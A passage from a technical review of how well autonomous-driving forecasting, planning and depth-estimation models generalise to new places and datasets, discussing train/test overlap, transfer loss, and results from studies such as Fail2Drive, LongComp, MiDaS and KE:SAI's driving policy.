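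| | ETH-Uni | Hotel | Zara1 | Zara2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Myriad | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Constant velocity with noise | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Baumann and colleagues call Myriad competitive, and on ETH-Uni and Hotel it is. On the two Zara scenes its error is more than three times that of Trajectron++ and about twice that of the noisy rule. (The last row comes from a different paper, so small differences from it mean little.)

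The labels may be part of the problem. ETH's annotators generally marked people's heads, while UCY's seem to have marked their feet. This doesn't affect a forecaster that works on a ground plan, but Myriad works on the image itself, so Baumann and colleagues had to correct for the difference by hand. An imperfect correction would do the most harm on the Zara scenes, which come from UCY, but Baumann and colleagues did not test this. Myriad was also tested further from its training data than Trajectron++, because it had never trained on either dataset, while for Trajectron++ only the scene was new.

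### When the test streets are also training streets

Driving datasets are usually split by whole recordings, so no single drive appears in both the training and test sets. The same streets and junctions can still appear in both, because the recording cars drive the same routes repeatedly.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured the geographic overlap between training and test data for online mapping, which draws the lane lines, road edges and crossings around a car from its sensors. In nuScenes, which covers only about 5 square kilometres of Boston and Singapore, 85.5% of test samples lie within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, which covers 17 square kilometres of six American cities, the share is 41.9%. The researchers drew new splits that assign each area to only one set, which cut the share to 1.1% in nuScenes and zero in Argoverse 2. They kept the training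 sets the same size and spread the types of neighbourhood evenly across the sets.

The usual score for this task is mean average precision (mAP), where 100 is perfect and a predicted line counts only if it lies within a set distance of the true one (the limits are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres). On nuScenes, the best camera-only method, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 when the researchers trained and tested it on the new split. On Argoverse 2, it fell from 65.3 to 55.2.

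Two further findings suggest that this fall comes from memorisation rather than harder test areas. First, with the original split, one model correctly drew a side road that none of the car's cameras could see, and a lane divider hidden behind trucks. Second, MapTRv2 was also trained on nuScenes video frames that mapping researchers usually leave out, which gave it four times as many training samples from the same drives. Its score rose by as much as 24.9 points on the original split, where the test streets overlap with the training streets, but by at most 0.7 on the new one.

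The ranking of the methods hardly changed between the splits, so the leaky split was mostly reliable for identifying the best method. Finer conclusions were less reliable. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as a side task raised its score from 56.6 to 59.8 on the original nuScenes split, but gave no significant gain on the new one.

They also made harder splits that hold out whole cities, or nearly so. Both nuScenes versions train on Boston and part of Singapore and test on other districts of Singapore, so neither tests a model on a new city. MapTRv2 averaged 21.4 on them. The Argoverse 2 splits do hold out whole cities, and the average there was 45.5, about ten points below the split by neighbourhood. The score was 48.8 with Pittsburgh held out, 47.2 with Miami held out, and 40.5 with the four smaller cities held out together, so the estimate of how well a method generalises depends on which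 cities are held out.

The first Argoverse dataset had a geographical split, but its larger successor and the Waymo dataset do not. Motion forecasters trained on the latter two are therefore also tested on streets from their training data. The effect on them is probably smaller, because a forecaster normally receives the map as an input and gains less from memorising it. It could still memorise what drivers tend to do at a particular junction.

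### One simulated town for training, another for testing

Researchers test driving policies largely in simulators because a recording cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked later. The most common simulator is CARLA. The paper that introduced it, *CARLA* (2017), provided two towns and started the lasting convention of training in Town 1 and testing in Town 2.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, built a stricter benchmark called NoCrash on the same two towns. An attempt succeeds only if the car reaches its goal within a time limit and without a serious collision. Their own policy learned by imitating ten hours of expert driving in Town 1. Its success rates were:

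| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

The change of town and weather lowered the policy's score by 7 points with no traffic and by 27 with regular traffic. The loss in dense traffic was smaller in points, at 18, but larger as a share of the original score, which was 42. A test on empty roads alone would have suggested that the policy transferred well. An older policy, from *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), transferred poorly even on empty roads, dropping from 79% to 24%.

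The benchmark has two weaknesses as a test of generalisation to new places. In the right-hand column, the weather changes along with the town. The protocol also includes no policy trained in Town 2, so it gives a source-to-target drop but no transfer loss, and the drop might occur because Town 2 is harder to drive in.

Codevilla and colleagues trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in Town 1 and got most of their best results with 10, particularly in the new town. This fits the theory that many samples from one domain can't replace samples from more domains. They also found that the policy learns to link low speed with not accelerating, because a car that is standing still in the training data nearly always stays still for the next moment. As a result, the car may never set off again after stopping at a light. The share of attempts that failed this way grew with the amount of training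 data.

The random seed also had a large effect on results. When Codevilla and colleagues trained the same policy twelve times with different seeds, success in traffic varied by up to 42%. Starting from a network already trained on photographs reduced this variation, but only slightly in dense traffic. A score from one trained policy in one new town is therefore weak evidence about the method used to train it.

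*End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019) suggests that extra training towns help when they supply something the first town lacked. The researchers trained one agent in a single town with American traffic lights and another in three towns, two with American lights and one with European. The two agents did about equally well in an unseen American-style town, but the first did very badly in an unseen town with European lights.

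CARLA now has many more towns, but *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a number of papers that still focus on the first two. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) uses a strict held-out test. It trains agents on six routes in each of Towns 5 and 6 and uses Towns 3 and 4 only for the final evaluation, never for choosing a checkpoint.

A test in a new town may still contain only familiar events. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out in *Fail2Drive* that CARLA benchmarks typically reuse the kinds of scenario and the objects that models saw in training. Their benchmark instead keeps the place fixed and changes what happens there. It has 100 pairs of short routes in Town 13. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and goal, but a pedestrian might cross the road in one and an animal in the other. The evaluation of *BLUE* (2026), a more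 recent driving model, already includes Fail2Drive.

Across seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes than on the familiar ones. The altered routes were passable, since a rule-based driver that Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended to cover the new scenarios, and that had access to the simulator's internal data, succeeded on 95.3% of them, against 97.0% of the familiar routes. The worst case was a wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models went from near-perfect scores to zero, including one with lidar, which measures the distance to a surface directly, regardless of what is printed on it.

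The ranking of the models also changed. PlanT 2.0, which receives exact object positions from the simulator, led on the familiar routes with 85.0% but fell to 58.0% on the unfamiliar ones, behind the lidar model's 61.1%. A test in a new town with the usual hazards could easily have failed to show this change.

### Holding out combinations

Researchers can choose which situations to leave out of training even with real recordings, which can't be restaged like this. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) did so with about 500,000 recorded paths from the Waymo dataset. It described each road user by an "ego" context, which covers the road user's own motion, its lane and nearby signs and signals, and a "social" context, which covers the positions and closing speeds of the road users around it. A clustering algorithm then sorted each kind of description into eleven groups.

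This allows two tests. In the closed-world test, the training data include both contexts but never together. For example, they might include cars turning at a junction and cars with someone close behind, but no car turning with someone close behind. In the open-world test, at least one of the two contexts is missing from the training data. A scaled-down version of MTR, a well-known forecaster, had errors 5.0% higher on unseen cases than on seen ones in the closed-world test and 14.7% higher in the open-world test, averaged over three measures.

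Stoler and colleagues chose the hardest contexts to hold out, so some of each gap could reflect difficulty rather than novelty. They reduced this problem by averaging results over bands of Kalman difficulty, the measure from Feng and colleagues, but cases within a band can still differ in difficulty. They also didn't train a model on the held-out cases for comparison. The difference between the two gaps is more convincing than either gap alone, because one gap was three times the other even though both test sets were about 20% harder than their validation sets. This suggests that new combinations of familiar things are much easier for a forecaster than unfamiliar things.

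Stoler and colleagues also reduced the gaps to 2.8% and 11.5% by adding a component that combines small learned modules according to the context, and by training the model to estimate how hard each case is. None of this tests generalisation to new places, because the data are split by road user, and two cars on the same street at the same moment can be on opposite sides of the split.

### Four industrial sites with no home advantage

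In one recent study, changing the place made almost no difference. Amiri and Eyers (2026), in *Industrial Kinematic Trajectory Model (IKTM)*, used satellite-positioning records from vehicles at four undisclosed industrial sites. Their model receives up to a minute of a vehicle's speeds and changes of heading, without coordinates or a map, and predicts both for the next second. They trained a version at each site and tested it at all four. These are the errors in speed (root mean square, in metres per second), with the home site in bold:

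| Trained at | Tested at A | Tested at B | Tested at C | Tested at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.118** | 0.128 | 0.141 | 0.151 |
| B | 0.133 | **0.140** | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| C | 0.130 | 0.119 | **0.134** | 0.144 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.165 | **0.163** |

The transfer loss, averaged over the twelve pairs of different sites, is about 0.001 metres per second. At site D, all three models trained elsewhere did better than the one trained there. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 metres per second mean little here, because the same-site results for B, C and D come from small validation sets, and site A had 179,151 training trips while B had 13,749. But training at the test site gave no systematic advantage, even though the sites differ. Fast vehicles make up 1.8% of the fleet at A and between 10.0% and 16.5% at the other sites.

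One possible explanation is that predicting the next second is easy anywhere. Repeating the current speed gives an error of 0.26 to 0.33 metres per second, depending on the site. The model roughly halves that, partly because one of its inputs is the true time left until the trip ends, which indicates when the vehicle is about to stop. When Amiri and Eyers replaced this input with uninformative values, the error at site A rose from 0.12 to between 0.19 and 0.20. The data are also smoother than real driving, because the position fixes are typically five seconds apart and the researchers filled the gaps with curves. Much of what the model predicts is therefore the continuation of a curve drawn by the same method at every site.

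Differences between the sites do appear when the model runs freely, with each prediction becoming its next input. Amiri and Eyers used the model trained at site A to generate whole trips for the other sites. At site B, the speed exceeded only 5% of the time was 6.9 metres per second for real vehicles and 9.1 in the generated trips. At site C, it was 11.7 for real vehicles and 8.8 in the generated trips. The generated speeds followed site A, partly because Amiri and Eyers had capped them at a limit taken from A's data. The researchers therefore claim transfer only for predicting the next manoeuvre from a vehicle's true recent history.

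An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose vehicles tend towards 12 metres per second at one site and 7 at another, and that each second a vehicle closes 2% of the gap to its site's usual speed. A model trained at the faster site would predict that a vehicle travelling at 7 at the slower site will be travelling at 7.1 a second later. This error of 0.1 is smaller than any in the table. If the model runs for a minute on its own predictions, it reaches 10.5, an error of 3.5. In a next-second test, the model is given the true speed every second, so the error cannot build up.

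Amiri and Eyers contrast their result with the sharp drops that Feng and colleagues found between driving datasets. But the driving forecasters predicted several seconds ahead and used coordinates, and either difference could contribute to the contrast. The pedestrian results suggest that coordinates matter, since replacing positions with steps removed most of the plain network's error on Hotel. The free-running speeds suggest that forecast length matters too. A second four-by-four table, with errors at five or ten seconds, would help to separate the two effects.

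## Training forecasters on one dataset and testing them on another

The four industrial sites shared a recording format, so a model trained at one could run at the others without converting the data. Public driving datasets must be homogenised first, and anything this removes or adds changes the task and therefore the model's errors.

### What homogenisation does to the task

Feng and colleagues convert Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes to a common format. They cut every recording to eight seconds, with two seconds of history and six seconds of future to predict. This is the usual task for nuScenes, but it removes three of the five seconds of history in Argoverse 2. A Waymo forecaster gets about one more second of history than usual and predicts six seconds ahead instead of eight, and both changes make the task easier.

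They also express each scene relative to the vehicle whose path the model must predict, which removes the dependence on absolute coordinates that hurt the plain pedestrian network on Hotel. Of the three datasets, only Waymo gives heights and vehicle sizes, so the common format omits both, and a forecaster no longer has direct information about whether a vehicle is a lorry or a small car. Map points are half a metre apart in all three datasets, but the extra points in nuScenes are interpolated and add no information about the road.

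Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, adapted the Waymo and Argoverse 2 datasets so that forecasters trained on one could be tested on the other. They used Argoverse 2's five seconds of history for both, which leaves 4.1 seconds to predict in Waymo's 9.1-second recordings. Waymo has no lane boundaries inside junctions and doesn't mark which lanes belong to a junction, so they removed lane boundaries and junction labels from Argoverse 2 as well, leaving a map of lanes and crosswalks. Waymo's benchmark requires forecasts for up to eight road users per scene and Argoverse 2's for one, so they selected one per scene from Waymo too. They took the first road user on Waymo's list that was visible throughout and wasn't the recording car. The list is unordered, so this amounts to a random choice.

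A homogenised model therefore has less information than it would have on its home benchmark, and its errors aren't comparable with those on the official leaderboards.

### Three datasets, three forecasters

Feng and colleagues trained three forecasters on each dataset and tested them on all three. These are the results for MTR, the largest of the forecasters, in Brier-minFDE:

| Trained on | Training paths | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
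|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

The model trained on Waymo has an error of 2.13 on Waymo and 3.10 on nuScenes, an increase of 0.97. The model trained on nuScenes has an error of 2.86 on nuScenes, so the transfer loss is only 0.24. The other 0.73 is the difference between the two models' errors on their own datasets.

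The transfer loss on nuScenes understates how poorly the Waymo model transfers, though, because nuScenes has so little training data that the model trained on it is a weak baseline. On nuScenes, the Waymo model does 0.83 worse than the model trained on all three datasets, which scores 2.27. On Argoverse 2, which has more than five times as much training data as nuScenes, the Waymo model's transfer loss is 1.55. The other two forecasters, Wayformer and AutoBot, show the same pattern. In all 18 cross-dataset tests, the transferred model did worse than the one trained on the target dataset.

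Waymo was the best training dataset for every forecaster, followed by Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes. The datasets rank the same way by size, so Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment using AutoBot and 30,000 training samples from each, and the order stayed the same. They attribute Waymo's advantage to its variety. Waymo has about twice the share of left and right turns, and only about 24% of its paths fall in the easiest band of Kalman difficulty, compared with 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2.

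The control also shows how much a weak local model can lower the measured transfer loss. AutoBot's transfer loss from Waymo to nuScenes is 0.37 with the full datasets and 1.04 with 30,000 samples from each.

The two experiments together show that a small training sample from the target dataset can reduce error more than a much larger one from another dataset. Increasing the Waymo training set from 30,000 paths to 1.8 million lowered AutoBot's error on Argoverse 2 from 4.04 to 3.23. Training on 30,000 paths from Argoverse 2 itself, one-sixtieth as many, gave an error of 2.90.

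MTR trained on all three datasets (the bottom row of the table) ranked first among public methods on the nuScenes leaderboard, with an average error of 0.96 metres for the best of five paths, against 1.02 for the runner-up. Compared with training on nuScenes alone, training on all three reduced its error on left turns from 4.85 to 2.82 and on right U-turns from 8.13 to 2.98, but barely changed its error on the hardest cases by Kalman difficulty (4.25 to 4.20).

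However, these are in-domain results, because the combined training set includes nuScenes. They show that a forecaster with a little local data benefits from a lot of data from elsewhere, which is useful to a company that has already started recording in a city. The table does not include a zero-shot test, which would train on two of the datasets and test on the third.

### Changing only the city

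Some differences in annotation probably survive the conversion, so Feng and colleagues also ran a test within a single dataset, nuPlan. They trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three cities, again measuring Brier-minFDE:

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

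The transfer loss averages 1.45 over the six pairs of cities and 1.76 over the six pairs of datasets in the 30,000-sample control. The smaller training sets may have inflated the figure for cities, but changing the city can evidently cause almost as much transfer loss as changing the dataset.

The model trained in Singapore had the highest average error, as Feng and colleagues expected, because people drive on the left there. But the side of the road can't be the whole explanation, since the Boston model did worse in Pittsburgh, where people also drive on the right, than in Singapore. The loss also depends on direction. It was 0.5 for the model trained in Pittsburgh and tested in Boston, and 1.7 for the reverse.

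### When the larger dataset seemed to transfer worse

Yao and colleagues had previously trained forecasters on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo. When they reversed the direction, they expected better transfer, because Waymo gave them 472,235 training samples and Argoverse 2 only 199,908. They found the opposite. The effect was largest for their own model, EP-Q, which describes every path as a polynomial, a smooth curve defined by a few numbers, and learns to forecast all the road users in a scene with equal weight. The table shows the average error of its single most likely path in metres, calculated from the home errors and drops that they report:

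| Trained on | Tested on Waymo | Tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.82 | 1.46 |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.14 | 1.16 |

The model trained on Argoverse 2 did slightly better on Waymo than on Argoverse 2. The model trained on Waymo had 78% higher error on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo. Yao and colleagues concluded that training on Waymo, the larger dataset, had made the models less robust.

But they based this conclusion on source-to-target drops, and the transfer losses don't support it. The transfer loss is 0.30 metres from Waymo to Argoverse 2 and 0.32 metres in the other direction, so training on the wrong dataset adds about the same error either way. The drops differ because Argoverse 2 is the harder test, even for a model trained on it. FMAE, another of their forecasters, had almost the same drop in both directions. When it was trained and tested on the same dataset, its error was 0.10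 metres lower on Waymo than on Argoverse 2, so its transfer loss must have been about 0.2 metres smaller when it trained on Waymo. Waymo, the larger dataset, was therefore the better source for that model.

Yao and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their result, one of which also explains why Waymo was the easier test. The creators of both datasets searched their recordings for road users who do something hard to predict. In Waymo's official task, the forecast starts after 1.1 seconds of history. If a car begins a left turn at three seconds and completes it at six, the forecaster has to predict the turn before it begins. In the converted task, which provides five seconds of history, the input includes the first two thirds of the turn, and the forecaster only has to continue the curve. Argoverse 2 already had five seconds of history, so the conversion left its difficult moments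 in the future. Yao and colleagues suggest that the easier task leaves models unprepared for a harder one. The table supports the claim that Waymo became easier, but not that this did any particular damage to transfer.

Their other explanation is that the recorded positions are noisier in Argoverse 2 than in Waymo. A polynomial can't follow every jitter in a recorded path, so it may help a model trained on noisy data and tested on clean data. A model trained on clean data and tested on noisy data would gain less. Yao and colleagues leave the question open because the datasets differ in both difficulty and noise. Adding a known amount of noise to the Waymo recordings would help to separate the two effects.

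The conflict with Feng and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. With their two-second history, Waymo and Argoverse 2 were about equally hard for MTR, which had errors of 2.13 and 2.08 when trained and tested on the same dataset, so the drop and the transfer loss agree. They also used several vehicles from each Waymo scene, which gave Waymo ten times as many training paths as Argoverse 2, compared with 2.4 times for Yao and colleagues. They scored the endpoint after six seconds, when errors have had longer to grow.

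One result in the second study doesn't depend on which measure of transfer is used. After training on Waymo, QCNet, with about 7.6 million parameters, had a lower minFDE on Waymo than EP-Q, which has 345,000 (0.70 metres against 0.80). On Argoverse 2, the same trained EP-Q was very slightly ahead (1.20 metres against 1.21), as one would hope from a narrower model class. The comparison isn't quite fair to QCNet, because limited memory forced Yao and colleagues to give it only the 50 road users and 80 map elements nearest the recording car.

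### Can the data predict the transfer?

*Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It covers 24 datasets, including the five pedestrian scenes from ETH and UCY, drone footage of German roundabouts, motorway traffic in three countries and the main datasets recorded from cars. Westny and colleagues trained a reduced version of QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, which gives 552 pairs. They scored every pair by minADE over three seconds, because the official test for at least one dataset goes no further.

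Westny and colleagues wanted to know whether comparing the datasets could predict these results. They trained a separate encoder network to compress each road user's recent motion and surroundings into a code of 32 numbers. During training, two other networks had to reconstruct the input and predict the future from this code, so the encoder had to preserve whatever is useful for forecasting. They then summarised each dataset by the mean and covariance of its codes, treating the codes as Gaussian.

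Their measure of distance is the KL divergence of the target's distribution from the source's. Unlike the term D in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, it changes when the source and target are swapped. Suppose two datasets have Gaussian speeds with the same average and differ only in standard deviation, which is 1 metre per second in one and 10 in the other. The divergence is 1.8 when the narrow dataset is the target and 47.2 when the wide one is. A model trained on the wide dataset has seen nearly every speed in the narrow one, but one trained on the narrow dataset has not seen most of those in the wide one.

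This asymmetry is strong between nuScenes and Waymo. The divergence is 358 with Waymo as the source and nuScenes as the target, and 36,602 the other way round. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern with MTR, where the transfer loss was 0.24 from Waymo to nuScenes and 5.25 from nuScenes to Waymo.

Over all 552 pairs, the rank correlation between divergence and error was 0.811, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order. The ratio of the datasets' mean speeds, which takes no learning to calculate, had a correlation of 0.624 with error. Three other distances between the same codes reached only 0.41 to 0.48, perhaps partly because all three are the same in both directions. The correlation for divergence depended little on the size of the codes, and was between 0.736 and 0.781 with 16, 64 or 128 numbers instead of 32.

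Judging by the codes, some datasets were also similar to ones that a person looking for extra training data would probably not have tried first. Several drone datasets were close to nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo, which were recorded from instrumented cars. Two American motorway datasets from the 2000s were close to a recent Chinese one.

The 0.811 figure calls for caution because the encoder trained on all 24 datasets, including the target, so the study doesn't show how well the method ranks sources for a dataset the encoder has never seen. Training the encoder on 23 datasets and scoring the 24th would test this. Even then, computing the score would require recordings from the target, and a builder who has those can run a forecaster on them and measure its error directly. The score is useful in practice for choosing among many possible sources without training a forecaster on each.

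The 552 pairs are also not independent, because each dataset appears in 46 of them. Unusually noisy labels in one dataset would affect all 46 of its pairs. Westny and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.782 to 0.840, which is about what the standard approximation yields for 552 independent pairs. For 24 independent pairs, the interval would be roughly 0.61 to 0.92. The appropriate width is probably between the two.

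Finally, the correlation is with the error on the target rather than the transfer loss, so it partly reflects how hard each target is. A car on a motorway travels much further in three seconds than a pedestrian does, so a forecaster trained on pedestrians predictably does badly on motorway data. A builder needs a ranking of sources for one particular target. Westny and colleagues tried this with Argoverse as the target and found that closer sources generally gave lower errors, but they measured this after fine-tuning on Argoverse, so the test wasn't zero-shot.

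### Forecasters designed to transfer

A forecaster that will be used on unfamiliar data can be given a fallback. The system from Li and colleagues switches between a neural forecaster and the constant-velocity rule, and the difficulty is knowing when to switch. As the forecaster trains, the system compares its predictions with the rule's and records which were more accurate. A second network, the router, learns from these comparisons to score predictions. Because the forecaster is poor early in training, the comparisons include many cases in which the rule is more accurate. A fully trained forecaster would produce far fewer such cases on its own training data.

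Li and colleagues reason that choosing between two predictions is easier than producing one, so the router should transfer better than the forecaster. In zero-shot tests between Waymo and Argoverse, the combined system did better than its individual predictors, particularly on long forecasts and where much of the data was unfamiliar. But the router can only choose between existing predictions, so when the neural forecaster misjudges a bend, the only alternative is a straight-line prediction.

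Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, make this objection and build the physics into the forecaster instead. A car with speed v and heading θ moves at v cos θ along one axis of the map and v sin θ along the other. A network estimates how fast the heading and speed are changing, and a numerical solver adds up the motion to get a path. For example, a car that travels at 10 metres a second and turns at 0.2 radians a second will be 9.9 metres further forward and 1.0 metre to the side after one second, in any city. Further network layers then combine this path with the map and the traffic to produce the forecast, which can depart from the equations.

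Zong and colleagues also try to make the model ignore map features peculiar to one city. During training, they replace half of its internal map features with random noise and penalise the model if its forecast changes. They call the other half "domain-invariant". This trains the model to forecast without half of its features, but it doesn't identify which features of a map vary from city to city. Invariant risk minimization needs several environments to identify those features, and in one of their two experiments Zong and colleagues train the model in a single city.

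Zong and colleagues trained a forecaster only on nuPlan's 35,058 scenes from Pittsburgh, then tested it on nuScenes. This split is unusually careful, because nuPlan and nuScenes both include Boston and Singapore, so a forecaster trained on all of nuPlan would be tested on familiar maps. In their other experiment, they trained on a tenth of Waymo's scenes and tested on nuPlan, whose cities don't appear in Waymo. They report clearly lower errors than competing forecasters in both experiments.

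### One driving policy on six benchmarks

Distance from a recorded path can be a poor measure of a policy's quality. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives the example of a human driver recorded at 100 km/h. A policy that stays in the lane but slows to 70 km/h is 18.75 metres from the recording on average. One that keeps its speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, is only 0.90 metres from it. KE:SAI, a research organisation, therefore helps to run a challenge in a simulator called AlpaSim, which penalises collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress. AlpaSim renders new camera images after every action, so a policy's mistakes affect the images it has to act on next.

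In November 2026, KE:SAI released a driving policy that uses one set of weights on six benchmarks. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), the policy was not tuned for any particular benchmark, yet it performs on par with the best published policies that also learned only by imitating human driving. It has 68 million parameters and trained on about 1,800 hours of public data in under a day, on one machine with eight GPUs. In AlpaSim, it finished ahead of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which trained on 80,000 hours of data.

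The policy's inputs are the front camera's current image, its image from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. KE:SAI treats the speed and target points as the main dangers in training, because each offers a shortcut, a way to score well on the training data without interpreting the scene.

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a car's current speed predicts its speed over the next few seconds well. A policy that relies on this shortcut will brake too late when the car ahead slows down. The shortcut also explains why the policy of Codevilla and colleagues sometimes stopped at a light and never set off again. Target points have a similar effect on steering. The human driver in the training data nearly always passes close to them, so a policy can learn to steer at the points and ignore the road, even when a point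 lies off the road. *LEAD* (2025) found that policies still did this despite existing countermeasures, and traced the problem partly to giving the policy too little information about the intended route.

Shortcuts like these are a problem for transfer because they can hold throughout one dataset and fail in the next. KE:SAI withholds the inputs that encourage shortcuts until the policy can manage without them. In the first of three training stages, the network learns only to perceive its surroundings. It then learns to drive with speed as an input but no target points. The last stage adds three target points but drops each with a probability of 91%, so all three are missing in about 75% of samples (0.91³). With the same amount of computation, this order worked better than giving the planner the target points from the start.

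Without target points, a driving network trained to minimise its average error would aim between the two paths at a fork, because some human drivers go left and others right. KE:SAI therefore uses a diffusion model, which can learn both paths and follow one.

It is harder to tell how far this policy generalises to new domains, because the benchmarks overlap with its training data. It was trained on about 1,650 hours from NVIDIA's Physical AI AV dataset, 124 hours from nuPlan and 7 hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes. AlpaSim's two tracks also use Physical AI AV and nuPlan. The test scenes are private and were not in the training data, but they share its cameras and recording style. NAVSIM, an earlier benchmark that KE:SAI's researchers helped to create, uses only nuPlan, so it would also be in-domain for this policy at the dataset level.

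The training data may also include the places used in the test. NVIDIA, KE:SAI and HKU's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) lists nine countries for the scenes in its Physical AI AV track, and NVIDIA says the full dataset covers 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. Training on so many places should help a policy drive in a city it hasn't seen, but a test on private scenes from the same collection doesn't isolate that ability. KE:SAI also published a log of more than 50 experiments behind the recipe. If scores on the six benchmarks guided the choices among them, the final policy benefited from model selection on the benchmarks used to test it, even though it uses the same weights for all six.

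A policy that has never trained on recorded driving avoids the overlap in training data. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues trained agents entirely in simulation by letting them drive among one another on maps from CARLA. They report that the agents, without further training, nearly matched the best known results on several planning benchmarks. The recorded traffic in these benchmarks is a new domain for the agents, but they are tested only on planning, while KE:SAI's policy must also interpret camera images.

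## Testing depth and detection models on datasets they never saw

A driving policy that works from camera images has to judge distances as well as plan. In *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019) trained a depth model, now known as MiDaS, on a mixture of five datasets and tested it on six others it had not seen in training. They called this way of testing "zero-shot cross-dataset transfer".

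### Why single-image depth needed this test

No single method of measuring depth works everywhere. Structured-light cameras have a short range. Laser scanners are expensive and return only scattered points when the scene is moving. Reconstruction from many photographs leaves out moving objects. Each dataset therefore covers the scenes that its equipment could handle, such as streets around one German city (KITTI) or rooms (NYU). A single photograph is compatible with many arrangements of distances, so a model has to rely on what scenes usually look like, which differs between streets and rooms.

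The table compares MiDaS with two versions of an earlier network, one trained on each dataset. Each figure is the percentage of pixels whose estimated distance is wrong by a factor of more than 1.25.

| | Tested on KITTI | Tested on NYU |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier network, trained on KITTI | 7.1 | 40.6 |
| Earlier network, trained on NYU | 61.6 | 8.7 |
| MiDaS, trained on five other datasets | 23.9 | 9.6 |

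In rooms, MiDaS nearly matches the specialist. On streets it has more than three times as many bad pixels as the specialist, perhaps because none of its five training sets is a driving dataset. (The networks differ in design, so these gaps are only rough transfer losses.)

The variety of the training data mattered more than the quantity. Ranftl and colleagues started from a network trained on ReDWeb, a carefully selected set of 3,600 images. Further training on 1.5 million frames of web video made its results on the six test sets 21% worse on average, while training on all five datasets together made them 22% better.

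Ranftl and colleagues used scores on the six test sets to decide the order in which to add training datasets and to compare two ways of mixing them, so their evaluation was not strictly zero-shot. This model selection on the target data probably helped only a little, since they compared eight mixtures and the best one used all the data.

### Fitting two numbers to the answer

MiDaS predicts disparity, the inverse of distance, only up to a scale and a shift, so its outputs aren't in metres. This is because some of its training data, such as 3D films, come from cameras with unknown settings, so their depths have an unknown scale and offset. Before scoring an image, the evaluator finds the scale s and shift t that best fit the outputs d to the true disparities d*, by minimising the sum of (s·d + t − d*)² over the pixels.

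Suppose a photograph shows three surfaces, and the model outputs 9, 4 and 1 for them:

| | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance (metres) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| True disparity (1/distance) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Model output | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.05 × output + 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

With s and t both equal to 0.05, the error is zero. This result is meaningful because the same two numbers have to work for every pixel. If the model had output 4, 9 and 1, no scale and shift would have brought the error to zero.

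But finding s and t requires the true distances, which a machine in use doesn't have. A second model that put the surfaces at 3, 6 and 15 metres would also get a perfect score, with s = 1.5 and t = 0. A third that put them at 2.2, 5 and 20 metres would too, because its disparities are all too low by the same 0.05. The third model puts the near surface almost in the right place but the far one at twice its true distance, so the shift can hide errors in the shape of a scene as well as in its size.

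In the earlier braking example, a car at 50 km/h needed 19.3 metres to stop. If a queue of traffic is 16 metres ahead and such an error makes the depth model put it at 24 metres, the planner will wrongly calculate that the car has room to stop.

Some uses tolerate errors in scale better than others. *LG-VLN* (2026), on robots that navigate by following written instructions, points out that a roughly uniform change of scale preserves directions, the order of surfaces and which routes are passable. However, most of the depth error in its tests came from scale that varied from one frame to the next, and fitting the scale separately for each frame would hide that variation.

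### Models that output metres

Metric depth models output distances in metres, so researchers can score them without first fitting their predictions to the measured depths. The main obstacle to generalising to new datasets is that the correct distance depends on the camera lens as well as the image.

*Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) handles differences in focal length by relabelling the training data. The size of an object in a picture is proportional to the focal length divided by the distance, so a van 20 metres away through a lens with a focal length of 600 pixels looks the same as one 40 metres away through a lens of 1,200. During training, each true distance is multiplied by 300/f, where f is the focal length in pixels. Both vans then get the label 10, so the network has one right answer for the same picture. In use, multiplying the output by f/300, with f taken from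 the camera's specifications, recovers the distance.

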